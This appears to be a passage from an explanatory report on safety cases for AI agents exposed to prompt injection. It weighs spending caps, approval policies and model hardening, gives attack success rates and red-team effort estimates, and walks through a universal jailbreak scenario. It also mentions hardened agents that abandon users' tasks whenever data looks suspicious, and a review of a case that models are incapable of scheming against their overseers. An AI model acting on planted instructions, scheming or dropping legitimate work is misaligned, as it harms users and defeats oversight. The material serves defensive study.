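Suppose the example fleet's payment software blocks spending above $2 per task, and the agents have no other way to do harm. With 500 encounters a day, the fleet could lose at most $1,000 a day, even if every planted instruction worked. This limit doesn't depend on the success rate, but it does depend on the encounter rate. If encounters doubled, the cap would have to fall to $1 to keep the same limit. A $2 cap would have blocked the $3 payment requested on the fake license page, but it would also block almost every purchase that anyone would want an agent to make.

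Rules that the developer only explains to the model are weaker. In tests with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, OpenAI compared models with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's data leak rate hardly changed, going from 4.3% to 4.5%. These tests did not focus on planted instructions, and a model that follows an attacker's text may also ignore the policy. The tests show that asking for approval prevents many mistakes, but they can't establish a maximum loss.

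Approvals take users' time. If 5% of the fleet's tasks required one and each took 10 seconds, users would spend about 139 hours a day approving things. At $20 an hour, that time would cost about $2,800 a day, or 14 times the fleet's expected losses. Requiring approval only for payments over $500 might affect one task in 1,000 and cost about $56 a day. People who see fewer requests are also more likely to read them. These inputs are invented, but they show why a company might reasonably accept some risk from small payments.

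Hardening a model can cause a similar problem. Zorz explains that agents hardened with standard methods can learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, which ends the user's task along with the attack. Even a clumsy planted instruction could then disrupt the agent. But hardening can avoid this. Researchers trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request, and one hardened model then completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. Attackers who kept rewriting their texts for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the hardest cases.

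Restricting an agent's actions does little against attacks that only change what it tells the user. Chen and colleagues measured these separately from attacks that changed something in an application. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 40.6% of answer-only attacks and 7.9% of application attacks. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.4% and 28.5%. An agent that can't make payments can still recommend a fraudulent investment, and the user can then pay for it. Inserting promotional text also only requires changing the answer.

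Limits on what an agent can do also tend to loosen, because customers ask for agents that do more. A safety case that depends on those limits should lapse whenever the agent gains a new tool or a higher spending limit.

### Attacker effort, and what changes with a third party

The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues combines several of these arguments. It concerns novices who ask an AI assistant to help them cause large-scale harm, and it measures safeguards by how much extra work they create. Its risk formula, put simply, is:

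**risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success**

The average depends on how long people are willing to work. Suppose a harmful project requires answers to 40 requests, and a novice using an assistant without safeguards would get through two a day, finishing in 20 days. If a red team (people hired to attack the system) finds that getting around the safeguards adds a day per request, the project takes 60 days. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the safeguards cut the number who get all 40 answers by a factor of five.

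The hypothetical developer tries to keep the measurement accurate. It pays the red team well for successes and gives them at least the resources that novices would have. It trains on the red team's requests only when patching a specific weakness, because otherwise the safeguards could become good at stopping only that team. This addresses much of what Nasr and colleagues criticize in fixed tests.

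Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to correct a problem within a month of seeing that risk will exceed the threshold. In the paper's simulation, a universal jailbreak (a method that gets the model to comply with any request) appears without warning. Risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices still need a long time to carry out their projects, so a one-month response is quick enough.

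A third party who plants text for someone else's agent breaks several parts of this argument:

- The model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly. For planted instructions, the number of attempts is the quantity that is changing, and it rises when attacks start to pay.
- Banning accounts and checking identities add to a novice's work. Someone who plants text on a web page needs no account with the developer, except perhaps for testing.
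- A novice has to spend weeks on the harmful project even after getting around the safeguards. A thief's text can work on thousands of agents, and each payment takes seconds.
- The red team has to be at least as capable as novices with less than $30,000. Professional criminals may be better than the red team.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Planted instructions that make an agent pay someone can cause serious harm in a few requests.

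Measuring effort can still be useful if the developer compares it with the attacker's income. Suppose a red team needs 40 hours to find a text that works, and a criminal values that time at $2,000. The text reaches 300 agents a day, works on 10% of them and earns $50 each time, or $1,500 a day. The criminal loses $500 if the developer blocks the text after one day, but makes $1,000 if blocking takes two. Fast patching serves the same purpose as account bans in the misuse case, and the developer can measure its speed. Clymer and colleagues assume that their developer updates its models every 24 hours, which would be just fast enough here.

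### Three kinds of change

The four arguments fail under different conditions. The table compares them under steady growth, a sudden campaign using one effective text, and an attack aimed at a particular victim.

| Argument | Steady tripling each year | Sudden campaign | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the attack | Holds for each attack, but total losses grow | Holds if the testers found texts as good as the attacker's | Holds only if the testers were as skilled and well informed |
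| Expiry date | Holds until the date if the growth estimate is right | Fails at once if the jump exceeds the remaining margin | Covers the average loss, not one large theft |
| Monitoring | Gives months of warning | Gives warning once victims start reporting | Gives no warning, since one theft barely changes the count |
| Limits on the agent | Cap each loss, but the total grows | Cap each loss from the first day | Cap the loss, unless the attacker can do harm within the limits |

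The fake invoices for about $88,000 sent to financial controllers show how different the last column is. One such payment equals about 88 days of losses at the fleet's threshold. An expiry date calculated from web scans would not account for it, and it would not activate the trigger of 30 reports. A rule that the agent can't pay a new recipient more than $500 would limit the loss to $500, whoever wrote the invoice and however good the hidden text was.

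For steady growth, limits and expiry dates work well together. If a spending cap lowers the average harm per successful attack from $40 to $4, the fleet's margin grows from 5 to 50. At growth of 6.08 times a year, the claim then lasts about 26 months instead of 11. Monitoring helps if the growth estimate is wrong. A developer choosing which of the four measures to adopt first should probably start with limits on the most damaging actions, because only those limits still work when the forecast is wrong, the testers missed something and nobody has reported a loss.

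### What standards and regulators ask

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe for "a given application in a given environment". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses this definition. Attackers are part of an AI agent's environment, so a large rise in their numbers can undermine its safety case.

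*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses Google DeepMind's argument that its models were not capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against their overseers. The review recommends stating in advance what will force a reassessment, including model updates, changes in how people use the system, and new threat intelligence. It also recommends explicit conditions under which the case stops being valid, such as a different model version or deployment, because without them even a well-constructed case "degrades silently".

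The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Article 9 describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that lasts for the system's whole life. Article 15 calls for resilience against unauthorized third parties who try to change a system's behavior by exploiting its weaknesses, which describes planted instructions well. Both articles cover only uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit decisions, so they don't apply to most agents that shop or sort mail.

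None of these documents gives a number for how far an attack rate may rise before a safety claim lapses, so developers have to choose one. For the example fleet, a claim with all the necessary conditions might read: "Expected harm from planted instructions will stay below $1,000 a day until the end of 2027. This applies to the current model with its present tools and spending cap. The claim lapses early if the operator receives 30 reports of successful attacks in 30 days, or if outside tests find an attack success rate above 5%." With a margin of 50, the claim would hold even at the fastest growth rate in the expiry table, but not after a fiftyfold jump.
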